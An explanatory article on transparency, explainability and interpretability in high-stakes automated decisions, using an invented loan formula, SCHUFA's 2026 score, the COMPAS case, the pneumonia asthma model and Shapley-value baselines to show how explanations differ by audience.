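# Transparency and explainability in AI: what engineers, affected people and the public each need to be told

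## What is an automated decision, and why can it be hard to explain?

People ask for transparency and explainability in artificial intelligence (AI) systems, above all in those that help decide who gets a loan, a job or a public benefit. Transparency is about what information about a system is available to those with a stake in it, while explainability is about whether a particular person can understand the reasons for its results.

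An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or largely shapes, using data about that person. How much is left to humans varies. Upstart (2026), an American lending marketplace whose models serve more than 100 banks and credit unions, reports that over 90% of its loans go through with no human intervention on its side. A German bank typically gets a credit score from SCHUFA, a credit bureau with data on about 68 million people, and considers the score alongside other information. Even then, the software may in effect have made the decision. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a score counts as an automated decision when it largely determines whether someone gets a contract, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report from vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations.

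### Written rules and learned models

Some of this software only applies rules that people wrote. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan give the example of government agencies that program their existing rules on who can get benefits into a computer. A caseworker with the rulebook could run the same check by hand, only more slowly. Such systems can still go badly wrong, because programmers can misread a policy or fill its gaps with their own judgment, and a fixed form leaves no room for facts that nobody foresaw. Arkansas used software to assess whether sick people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. It had a field for foot problems, and because one person was an amputee, an assessor entered that the person had none.

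A machine-learned model gets its rules from examples. A lender might start with records of past borrowers, each containing features (items of information such as income) and an outcome (whether the borrower repaid). A training program gives each feature a provisional weight, then repeatedly compares the resulting predictions with the actual outcomes and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The result is a mathematical function that takes a new applicant's features and returns a number. Engineers call the values set by training, such as these weights, the model's parameters. Training can use a very large number of examples. Upstart's *Letter to Shareholders* for 2025 puts the company's training data at more than 100 million repayment events.

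Other models learn to imitate past human judgments, such as the grades teachers gave to essays, but they can reach similar results in a different way. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that software rewarding sophisticated vocabulary may match teachers' grades fairly well without checking whether the essay makes sense. Describing how teachers grade would then be a poor explanation of the software's grades.

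How a rule was made affects how people can justify it. If a committee decided that each missed payment should cost an applicant eight points, someone can ask the committee why. If the number came from training a model, the immediate answer is that eight helped to predict repayment in the old data. People still made choices earlier, when they picked the outcome to predict and the features to use. Training can also make one part of the reasoning clearer, because a team that trains a model must at least state what it is trying to predict, whereas committees often leave no clear record of their reasons.

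### From a score to a decision

A model usually outputs a number. The organisation using the model turns that number into a decision by picking a threshold and treating people above it differently from people below it. The threshold is a policy choice, so a bank that wants fewer unpaid loans can raise it and refuse some applicants it would have approved last month, even though neither they nor the model has changed. An explanation of the score alone therefore leaves out part of the reason for a refusal.

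Often a human reviewer sees the score before the decision is final and can confirm the result, overturn it or ask for more documents. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include software that ranks applicants for social housing, whether it replaces an official's decision or only influences it. How much the reviewer adds depends on how much time and authority they have. Organisations tend to automate where human judgment is too slow or too expensive, and *Transparency and Accountability*, a textbook chapter for engineers, notes that reviewing every decision is often not feasible in such settings. Content moderators and fraud teams at large platforms report having to rush even through the small share of cases that reach them, so the existence of a reviewer is weak evidence that anyone considered a particular case carefully.

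### High stakes and the people involved

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake can seriously damage someone's life or prospects. A music service's song suggestion is not high-stakes, and nobody needs a formal account of it. *Annex III* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, is a useful working list of high-stakes decisions. It covers credit scoring, but not the detection of financial fraud; hiring, promotion and dismissal; eligibility for public benefits and healthcare; the triage of emergency patients; predictions that a person will re-offend; and tools that help judges research facts and law.

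A decision also matters more when the person affected has no alternative. Someone who is denied a state benefit has no other provider to apply to. A borrower refused by one bank can in principle try another, but this helps less if both banks use the same score. SCHUFA says its current score applies across banking, telecommunications and retail.

Such a decision involves several parties. The developer builds the system, and the deployer uses it to make decisions about people. They may be one firm, as when a bank trains its own model, or two, as when a bank buys a score from a credit bureau. The human reviewer works for the deployer and handles individual cases. An auditor or regulator examines the system from outside, usually across many cases. The decision subject is the person the deployer decides about, such as a borrower, job applicant, patient or defendant. The wider public lives under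 the institutions that use the system, and its members may become decision subjects later, even if they never face this particular system.

A developer can inspect the model and its training data, while a decision subject may have only a letter with the outcome. A loan applicant may not even know whether a human, a hand-written rule or a learned model produced the answer. Sometimes the deployer's own staff do not know either. *Transparency and Accountability* mentions reports of managers who did not know that a screening tool was automatically discarding many applicants for their vacancies.

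### A small loan model

An invented example makes it possible to compare different explanations of one refusal. Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula:

> Score = income in thousands of euros − 8 × missed payments + 2 × years at current address

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 25. One applicant earns €30,000 a year, has missed two payments and has lived at the same address for one year.

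| Feature | Applicant's value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 | +30 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −16 |
| Years at current address | 1 | +2 |
| **Score** | | **16** |

The score is nine points short, and the lender refuses the loan.

This model is simple enough that anyone who can add and multiply can read it and check the result. The formula would look the same whether a committee or a training program chose the weights. A real model may have thousands of features or billions of parameters, too many for anyone to check by reading.

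Some real scores are nearly as simple, however. In 2026 SCHUFA introduced a score that runs from 100 to 999 and adds up points for twelve criteria. According to PwC Legal, a law firm, the previous method used about 250 data points. Two of the twelve criteria closely resemble features of the invented model. A person with no recorded payment disruption gets 264 points, while someone who has had one and resolved it can get as few as 100. According to SCHUFA's *Age of the current address*, a person gets nothing for the first seven months at an address, then six points, rising to 63 in the tenth year and a maximum of 94 from the twentieth. SCHUFA's reason is that, statistically, people who have moved recently run into payment difficulties more often.

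Publishing the points has not satisfied everyone. vzbv collected complaints made to consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. Some people could not tell which factors had lowered their rating. Others understood a criterion but objected to it. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" one person in Hesse asked. A 22-year-old complained that ordinary circumstances of being young were counted as risks. The centres picked out striking cases, so the report cannot show how common such complaints are. But the cases do show that a person can know how the points add up and still not know why an address should earn any.

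### Three sources of opacity

Opacity is the condition of a system whose workings people cannot see or cannot understand. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell published a paper, *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, that separated three sources of it. The loan model can illustrate each:

- Secrecy: the lender keeps its weights confidential, so the applicant cannot check the sum.
- Lack of technical literacy: the lender publishes its computer code, but the applicant cannot read code.
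- Complexity: the lender replaces the formula with a model of several thousand interacting features, and even the engineer who trained it cannot follow how they produced one refusal.

The distinction is useful because addressing one source may do nothing about another. Disclosure ends secrecy, and teaching or expert help can make up for a lack of technical knowledge, but neither makes a complex model simple. Burrell illustrated complexity with a small neural network, a model built from layers of simple connected calculations, that recognised handwritten digits. Its weights could be inspected, but they did not divide the task into steps a person would recognise, such as looking for a horizontal bar or a closed loop.

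A serious argument for secrecy is that people who know how a model works may game it, for instance by moving money into an account for a few days before applying for credit. The strength of this argument depends on the features the model uses. Applicants cannot quickly fake ten years at an address, and if publishing the weight on missed payments leads people to pay on time, the lender has lost nothing. The danger is greatest where a model relies on superficial signs, as a spam filter does when it looks for certain words. Even there, *Transparency and Accountability* observes, outsiders can learn a lot by querying the model and watching the results, so secrecy makes gaming harder but does not rule it out.

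Complexity is the least settled of Burrell's three sources. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) asks which of five common properties of these networks are enough to produce each of two kinds of opacity. The answer matters in practice because using a smaller network would solve the problem if size were the only cause, but might help little if the cause is how networks represent information.

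### Local and global explanation

A local explanation concerns one result. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives the example "Why did my loan get rejected?" A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general. For the invented lender, the table of the applicant's points is a local explanation, and the formula and its threshold are a global one.

For complex models, an explanation of either sort is often a second, simpler model that imitates the original. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines such explanations formally. A simpler model *T* is a local explanation of the original model *f* at a case *x\** if *T* has low complexity and its results stay close to those of *f* for every case within a radius *r* of *x\**, given a choice of *r* and of how to measure the distance between cases. For a global explanation, *T* must stay close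 to *f* across all the cases for which people intend to use the model.

The choice of that radius makes no difference to what the loan formula's explanation says about missed payments, because each one takes eight points off anyone's score. It would matter if the lender took off eight points for people earning less than €40,000 and three points for everyone else. "Each missed payment takes off eight points" would still be a correct local explanation for the applicant on €30,000, but it would be false for someone on €60,000. If the analyst chose a radius wide enough to include both people, the explanation would not hold for the whole neighbourhood. Someone also has to decide how to measure distance, including how many euros of income count as equal to one missed payment.

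Someone with a full global understanding of a model can also explain any single prediction, as *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) notes. But a local explanation, such as one applicant's, reveals little about how the model treats people in other circumstances. For large models a global explanation is often out of reach, so researchers commonly settle for local ones, or for an account of one part of the model. They can also combine many local explanations to approximate a global one. With the altered loan rule, explanations for a few hundred applicants at different incomes would be enough to reveal the break at €40,000.

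## How does transparency differ from explainability?

Publishing a model is different from explaining its results, but people call both *transparency*, and sometimes use the word for choosing a simple model. This makes a requirement to be transparent ambiguous. A rule that requires a lender to be "transparent" might mean that it must publish its formula, send refused applicants a clear explanation, or stop using a model nobody can follow.

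### Two words in the international standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover transparency and explainability in separate clauses of their general AI vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022). In that standard, transparency means that relevant stakeholders can get appropriate information about a system. Explainability means that the system can express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand, according to *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, an article from the French telecoms company Orange. ITI (2022), a technology trade association, adds that an explanation in this sense should give the reasons for the system's decision without arguing that the decision was the best one available.

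In 2025 the same committee gave each word a document of its own. The one on transparency, ISO/IEC 12792 (2025), is a long list of things an organisation might disclose, sorted into four levels:

- Context, such as labour practices and effects on the environment.
- The system, including its intended purposes and the uses its maker rules out.
- The model, including the algorithm and how the developer built it.
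- The datasets, including where they came from and their known biases.

Very little of this concerns why a system produced a particular result. The invented lender could fill in every entry for its loan model without mentioning a single applicant. It could also leave a good deal out, because ISO/IEC 12792 accepts that releasing proprietary code may be inappropriate, that publishing data labellers' pay may invade their privacy, and that an organisation may weigh the costs of each disclosure against its benefits. Whoever is disclosing therefore has much discretion over what counts as "appropriate information".

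ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) defines explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". The 2022 definition refers to humans in general, so a list of factors that only a statistician could follow might satisfy it. Under the newer definition, explainability depends on the audience, so the same system can be explainable to its engineers but not to borrowers. ISO/IEC TS 6254 also explicitly excludes transparency from the concept.

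Even these two related documents define transparency slightly differently. ISO/IEC 12792 keeps the older idea that information must be "made available", while ISO/IEC TS 6254 changes this to "communicated". A lender that posts its formula on an obscure web page has made it available, but has arguably not communicated it to a borrower who never finds the page. BSI, the UK's national standards body, then presented TS 6254, the explainability document, under the title *Making AI Systems Decision-Making Transparent*.

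Participants at a workshop on early drafts of both documents, described in AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability*, proposed that transparent information should have to be "meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable". That would have moved much of explainability into transparency. The participants also noted that complete disclosure may be neither meaningful nor understandable precisely because it is complete. The published definitions instead require only appropriate information.

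### Reasons that did not produce the result

The word "reasons" in the 2025 definition has a more serious ambiguity, because ISO/IEC TS 6254 counts both rationales and justifications as reasons. A rationale is the information on which the system actually based its decision. A justification is information that would be sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not it affected the system.

Suppose a lender uses a complex model that rejects someone's loan application mainly because of their postcode. In its letter, the lender instead mentions two missed payments, which would have been enough for a refusal under its written lending policy. By the standard's definitions, this justification is an explanation if the borrower can understand it. The borrower would reasonably believe that the lender had told them what happened, and would never learn that the postcode mattered.

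*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) makes the same distinction using a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian. Saying that the stop was lawful and safe justifies the decision but doesn't explain how the car's software reached it. A justification can still help a reviewer who wants to know whether a refusal is defensible, whatever the model did. It does harm when people mistake it for an account of how the model worked. Researchers use *faithfulness* to mean how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the result, and a clear explanation can be entirely unfaithful.

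### What, how and why

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability by the questions they can answer. According to its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its framework for managing AI risk, transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the result means to the user.

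For the refused applicant, the "what" is that the model gave a score of 16 and the lender refused the loan. The "how" is that the model added up the points for each feature to get that score. The "why" might be that people with missed payments have more often failed to repay, and that the lender will not accept the risk of lending to applicants who score below 25.

This conflicts with the ISO vocabulary, in which, at least as ITI reads it, explainability answers "why". A lender that promised to make its model explainable would have to give the applicant the reason for the calculation under the ISO vocabulary, but the calculation itself under the other scheme. The two questions also overlap more than they seem to. Someone who asks why they were refused may be satisfied with seeing the calculation, because they did not know the lender had counted their missed payments.

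NIST has changed how it defines these terms. A draft taxonomy (NIST, 2021) tied transparency to whether an output is sufficient to evaluate compliance, explainability to whether people can easily understand how a model operates, and interpretability to whether the output helps someone make a meaningful decision. NIST is now revising the 2023 framework, so the wording may change again.

### Part of transparency, or a property of the model

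The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, instead treats explainability as one of three parts of transparency. The other two are traceability, meaning records of the data and processes behind a decision, and communication, which includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Explainability here covers both a system's technical workings and the human decisions around it.

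This arrangement suits an organisation that wants a checklist and intends to complete it, but it is less useful for finding out what has gone wrong. A secretive lender that sends excellent letters explaining its decisions and an open lender with an incomprehensible model would both count as partly transparent, although they have opposite problems.

Computer scientists often use *transparency* in another sense. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Zachary Lipton, 2016) uses the word for a property of the model itself, the opposite of being a black box, and describes three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether someone can prove that it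 will settle on a single solution. The loan formula is simulatable, since anyone can do the sum on paper, and decomposable, since the eight stands for how much a missed payment counts against the applicant. Lipton warned that simple types of model lose these properties as they grow.

A simple formula locked in a safe is transparent in Lipton's sense, because a person could follow it, but not in the ISO sense, because the people with a stake in it have no access to it.

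Gyevnar and colleagues found the same split between European law and research on explainable AI. Researchers tend to treat transparency as a technical property that is valuable in itself, while the law treats it as a means to other ends, such as holding someone responsible when a system causes harm. A team could build a simulatable model and describe it as transparent in a paper without doing anything about who gets to see it.

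Even a simple model needs to be explained. Gyevnar and colleagues write that a linear regression, a weighted sum much like the loan formula, is interpretable to a reasonably skilled user, but its weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson. They reserve *explainable* for systems that automatically produce an explanation with the result. This definition seems too narrow for decisions about people, because it would exclude a bank employee going through the points with a customer.

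### Insight and translation

*A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms* (Lucic, Srikumar et al., 2021) defines transparency as providing insight into a model, and explainability as translating that insight into something a particular person can understand. The insight can concern the model's behaviour, meaning how it turns inputs into results, or the process around the model, such as where the data came from, what the model is for and which team monitors it.

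The translation depends on who needs it and why. Lucic and colleagues take the example of a method that divides credit for each result among the input features. An end user might want only a ranking of the most important features, while an engineer might need the same numbers plotted separately for every feature across all cases. An executive deciding whether to adopt the model might get more from a short document on its purpose and testing than from the ranking or the plots. Even a model simple enough to read needs translating, because someone has to choose how to present it.

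The paper describes a planned user study and reports no results, so it supports the distinction only by argument. It also doesn't specify who has insight into the model. If a bank's staff can see every weight and accurately explain a refusal to a customer, but show the model to nobody outside the bank, the customer has an explanation without any transparency.

The definitions used from here on take that possibility into account:

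- *Transparency* is the availability of relevant information about an AI system, its data, its makers and its use to those with a stake in it.
- *Explainability* is the degree to which the reasons for a system's behaviour or result can be given in a form that a particular person can understand.
- *Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can follow how the model itself turns inputs into outputs.

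These definitions stay close to the 2025 ISO documents, except that they give interpretability a separate meaning, similar to what Lipton called transparency. The main reason to prefer them is practical, since each property can be missing while the others are present, and each requires a different action. A lender improves transparency by releasing information, explainability by finding reasons and putting them in suitable words, and interpretability by changing the model.

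### Four systems compared

Four imaginary lenders show how much transparency and explainability can differ. The last column gives an ordinary applicant's answer, since an engineer's might be different.

| System | Transparent? | Explainable to the applicant? |
|---|---|---|
| Published points system | Yes | Yes |
| Large model with downloadable weights | In part | Hardly |
| Secret scorecard that issues true reasons | No | Yes |
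| Secret complex model | No | No |

With a published points system, the applicant can look up the points, add them up and see that the missed payments made the difference. SCHUFA's 2026 score is close to this, but complaints about the points it gives for an address show the limits of such an explanation. To answer them properly, SCHUFA would have to publish the statistics behind those points. A better explanation here requires more transparency, about the data as well as the points.

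Suppose a lender uses a large language model to assess applications, and anyone can download the model's parameters. Outsiders can run the model, change one detail of an application and see whether the result changes. But they cannot tell from the parameters why the model produced that result. ISO/IEC TS 6254 notes that a decision process stored as millions of parameters is not usually intelligible.

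The weights are also only part of what a developer can disclose. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. This makes the model far more transparent than most, but a person whose application it rejected would be no closer to knowing why.

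One lender uses the loan formula but keeps it confidential. In its letter, the lender tells the applicant that two missed payments lowered the score most, and that it would have approved the loan without them. Both statements are true, because the score would be 32 without the missed payments.

The applicant understands the refusal but cannot check whether it is correct. Suppose the lender meant to deduct 8 points for a missed payment, but a programmer typed 18. Someone with an income of €40,000, one missed payment and one year at their address would score 24 points instead of 34, and the lender would refuse them by mistake. A letter giving the missed payment as the reason would still be true, so only someone who could see the formula would find the error.

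Each letter that states the exact score also reveals a little of the secret formula. Two applicants with the same income and time at their address, one with one missed payment and the other with two, might compare letters and find scores of 24 and 16. They would then know that the extra missed payment lowered the score by eight points, at least for people like them. With enough letters, outsiders could reconstruct the whole formula. A lender that wants to keep its scorecard secret therefore has a motive to give vague reasons.

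If a lender keeps a complex model secret, the applicant gets a refusal and nothing else. Publishing the model would put the lender in the same position as the one with downloadable weights. Switching to a confidential scorecard would let it give true reasons, but nobody outside could check them. To match the lender with the published points, it would have to switch to a scorecard and publish it.

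### How much AI developers disclose

Stanford CRFM regularly measures transparency for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, their models and how people use them. In the December 2025 edition, the mean score for 13 companies was 41, down 17 points from 2024 but 4 points above 2023.

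| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Mean of 13 companies | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| xAI | 14 |
| Midjourney | 14 |

Part of the fall may come from a change in measurement, since Stanford CRFM changed the indicators for the first time in 2025 and made several of them harder to satisfy. But companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Among the nine companies scored in both years, Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, while IBM and Writer improved. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks.

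*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the accompanying paper, suggests that most large developers rank in the middle because they want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. The scores also reflect only the time of the assessment. The models assessed, listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which both companies have since replaced.

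The index supports describing downloadable weights as partial transparency. The five developers that release weights scored higher as a group than the eight that do not in every area measured, but three of those five, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, were in the bottom half overall. The index measures disclosure, so even IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that anyone could explain a particular answer from an IBM model.

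### COMPAS and *State v. Loomis*

The best-known legal dispute over a secret score began in Wisconsin, where prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in 2013 in connection with a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses criminal records and a questionnaire to estimate how likely a defendant is to re-offend. The scores put Loomis at high risk, and the judge referred to them when imposing a six-year prison sentence. The tool's developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), treated its method as a trade secret.

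Loomis saw the scores and the answers used to calculate them, but Northpointe would not disclose how COMPAS weighed the factors or turned them into a score. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not challenge the accuracy of a calculation he could not see.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal in 2016. It reasoned that Loomis could check whether the answers and the criminal record were correct, and that the score was not the only basis for the sentence. In the same position, the refused borrower could check that the lender had recorded two missed payments, but not whether each should lower the score by eight points.

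The court did limit how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must also include written warnings that the developer has kept the weighting secret, that the scores rest on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual, that some studies have raised concerns about the treatment of minority defendants, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

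The warnings are a kind of transparency because they give judges and defendants relevant information about the tool, but they do not explain any score. A judge who reads them learns to be careful but still cannot tell whether a particular defendant's score is too high, or by how much. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

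### Secrecy and complexity need different remedies

COMPAS is often called a black box, a phrase that covers two problems. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, distinguished them in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019): a model may be proprietary, or it may be too complicated for any human to understand. ISO/IEC TS 6254 now calls the first a closed box, where outsiders can obtain only the outputs, and the second an opaque box, where the decision process is unintelligible even to someone with access to the model's internals.

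If a model is hard to examine because its owner keeps it secret, the remedy is disclosure. Rudin prefers to replace a model that is too complex to understand with an interpretable one. Confusing the two problems wastes effort, as when someone builds software to explain a formula that its owner could publish.

COMPAS may well have been secret without being very hard to understand. Its developer, Equivant, said in 2018 that the risk assessment used only six inputs, although critics had counted 137 in the full questionnaire. If that is right, publishing the formula might have given Loomis most of what his appeal asked for.

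Secrecy also affected the research on COMPAS, because experts could not examine the model itself and argued about a substitute instead. In a 2016 investigation, the news organisation ProPublica fitted its own statistical model to COMPAS scores and concluded that race was associated with higher scores even after allowing for criminal history and age. Rudin objected that ProPublica's model was an imitation, and that it seemed to get the effect of age wrong, which could make race look more important than it was.

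Rudin's case for replacing complex models rests partly on an experiment with data from Broward County, Florida. A program that searches for short lists of rules produced a list that predicts re-arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant could apply it in a few seconds and could object to, for instance, its use of sex and age.

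This is good evidence about that kind of prediction, which uses a few well-defined facts and which no known method does very well. It is much weaker evidence about models that read scans or free text, where there may be no short list of rules. Rudin proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require developers to report how accurate an interpretable alternative is. Companies have a commercial reason to resist both proposals, because a model made of three rules is easy to copy and therefore hard to sell.

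### Seeing a system and understanding it

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), the communication scholar Mike Ananny and the AI researcher Kate Crawford listed ten limits of transparency as a route to accountability. They argued that seeing inside a system is different from understanding it, especially when its effects depend on how people and institutions use it. They also warned that an organisation can hide important facts among many trivial ones, that what someone saw last year may no longer hold because systems change, and that disclosure changes nothing if nobody has the power to act on it. The EU's highest court has similarly found that giving someone an algorithm does not amount to explaining a decision.

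Disclosure can help people who never read it, because experts can read it for them, although the objection is right about the individual who receives a page of code. From the loan formula, a consumer group could work out that someone who has lived at one address for 20 years gets 38 more points than someone who moved in a year ago, the same gain as from an extra €38,000 of income. No single refusal letter would have revealed this difference, but the group could then ask the lender for evidence that it is justified.

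Even limited disclosure allows some checks. ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County through a public records request and compared them with who was later arrested. Among defendants who were not re-arrested, Black people had received a higher-risk label almost twice as often as white people. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of re-offending for both groups. Each side could test the other's claim against the same records without knowing the formula. The Wisconsin court mentioned such concerns in its warnings and let courts keep using the scores.

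## What does an engineer need from an explanation?

An engineer working on a model usually has the access that Eric Loomis lacked. They can read its parameters, run it on any input and train it again. They want explanations to find out why the model fails, predict where it will fail next and change it. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) describes testing and debugging as developers' main reason for wanting explanations, and says users want help deciding how to act on a result.

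For an engineer, an explanation's most important quality is faithfulness. To find the mistyped penalty in the lender's secret formula, the engineer would need to know that the formula deducted 18 points for a missed payment, not just that the missed payment led to someone's refusal. A plausible explanation that named the wrong cause would be worse than none, because the engineer would change something that worked and leave the fault in place. Engineers can tolerate a long explanation full of numbers if it is accurate.

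### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large healthcare project from the mid-1990s in which researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients.

Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of features much like the loan formula. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

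The researchers also tried a system that learned written rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules, and one of them was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the project, reports that the doctors the team asked thought this was probably a true pattern in the data. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home.

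Accuracy figures could not reveal this fault. The test patients came from the same records as the training patients and had received the same care. The dangerous rule that gave people with asthma a low risk was therefore usually right in testing, and it improved the results. To see the problem, someone had to read the rule and know how hospitals treat asthma.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could correct it, for instance by removing asthma from the features, but they couldn't know what else needed correcting. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but an engineer could fix it by changing one weight.

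Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and used a generalised additive model. This kind of model uses a separate curve for each feature to show how the risk changes with that feature's value, then adds up the results. Theirs also included ten pairs of features. It reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a complex model that combines many decision trees. On this dataset, at least, the researchers lost no accuracy by using a model they could read.

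The new model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, and its curves showed other oddities nobody had been looking for. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to protect patients, perhaps again because patients with these conditions got earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and when the researchers checked the data, they found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered normal heart rates as zero.

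Reading a model this way works only if the reader can recognise a mistake. The asthma rule looked wrong to anyone with a little medical knowledge. A harmful pattern that agreed with what doctors expected might have stayed in the model.

### Dividing a score among the features

When engineers cannot read a model, they often explain its result with feature attribution, which divides the result among the input features. Many attribution methods use Shapley values, which were developed in cooperative game theory to share the gains from a joint effort among the participants. Here the features are the participants and the model's result is the gain.

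The calculation needs a baseline to compare the case with, such as an average applicant. Starting from the baseline, the engineer switches one feature at a time to the real applicant's value and records how much the score changes. The order of the switches can affect the results, so the engineer repeats this for every possible order and averages each feature's changes. For a feature *i*, out of *n* features in total, the formula is:

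> φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that does not include *i*, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The term *v(S)* is the model's score when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and all others have the baseline values. The second bracket is the change in score when feature *i* is switched to the applicant's value after the features in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With three features there are six orders, and a given feature comes first in two of them, so the empty set gets a weight of one third.

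Suppose the lender's average applicant earns €40,000, has missed 0.5 payments and has lived at the same address for five years. That gives a score of 46, which is 30 points more than the refused applicant's 16. Changing the income from €40,000 to €30,000 takes off ten points. Going from 0.5 missed payments to two takes off twelve, and going from five years at an address to one takes off eight. These contributions add up to the 30 points. The order of the changes makes no difference, because in this formula the effect of one feature never depends on another.

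The order does matter under the altered rule, which lowers the penalty for a missed payment to three points once income reaches €40,000. The average applicant then scores 48.5. If the engineer switches the income first, the score falls by 12.5 points: ten for the lower income, and 2.5 because the deduction for half a missed payment rises from 1.5 points to four. If the engineer switches the missed payments first, switching the income afterwards lowers the score by 20 points: ten for the lower income, and ten because the deduction for two missed payments rises from six points to 16. Income's contribution is the average of the two changes, −16.25. By the same method, missed payments contribute −8.25 and the address still contributes −8.

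Under either rule, the refused applicant scores 16 and would lose eight points for another missed payment. But missed payments contribute −12 under one rule and −8.25 under the other, because the average applicant is on the other side of the income limit. A Shapley value describes the difference between an applicant and a baseline, not how sensitive the score is to a feature.

Part of the appeal of Shapley values is a mathematical guarantee. They are the only way of dividing the score that meets four conditions:

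- The contributions add up to the whole difference from the baseline.
- A feature that never changes the score gets zero.
- Two features that always have the same effect get equal contributions.
- If a model is the sum of two others, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions in those two.

But the guarantee applies only once someone has chosen the baseline and decided how to fill in the other features. Exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical, because each additional feature doubles the number of sets. The 46 features in the pneumonia data would produce about 70 trillion sets. Software such as the widely used SHAP package therefore estimates the values for many kinds of model, or uses shortcuts that work only for particular kinds.

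### Choosing a baseline

The engineer could also compare the applicant with the average refused applicant, who earns €28,000, has missed 1.5 payments, has spent four years at the same address and scores 24. The table shows the contributions under the original formula.

| Feature | Compared with the average applicant | Compared with the average refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | +2 |
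| Missed payments | −12 | −4 |
| Years at current address | −8 | −6 |
| **Total difference** | **−30** | **−8** |

The largest factor changes from missed payments to the address, and income goes from lowering the applicant's score to raising it. Both columns are faithful to the model. The left one explains why this person scored lower than applicants in general, and the right one explains why they scored lower than other people the lender refused. An engineer who reads that "the address was the largest factor" without knowing the baseline could easily investigate the wrong feature.

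Some organisations present attributions without the baseline. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) describes a company that helps lenders explain their credit models by showing each feature's percentage share of the result, as in "55% of the decision was decided by your age". For the invented applicant, the address would account for 27% of the decision with one baseline and 50% with the other.

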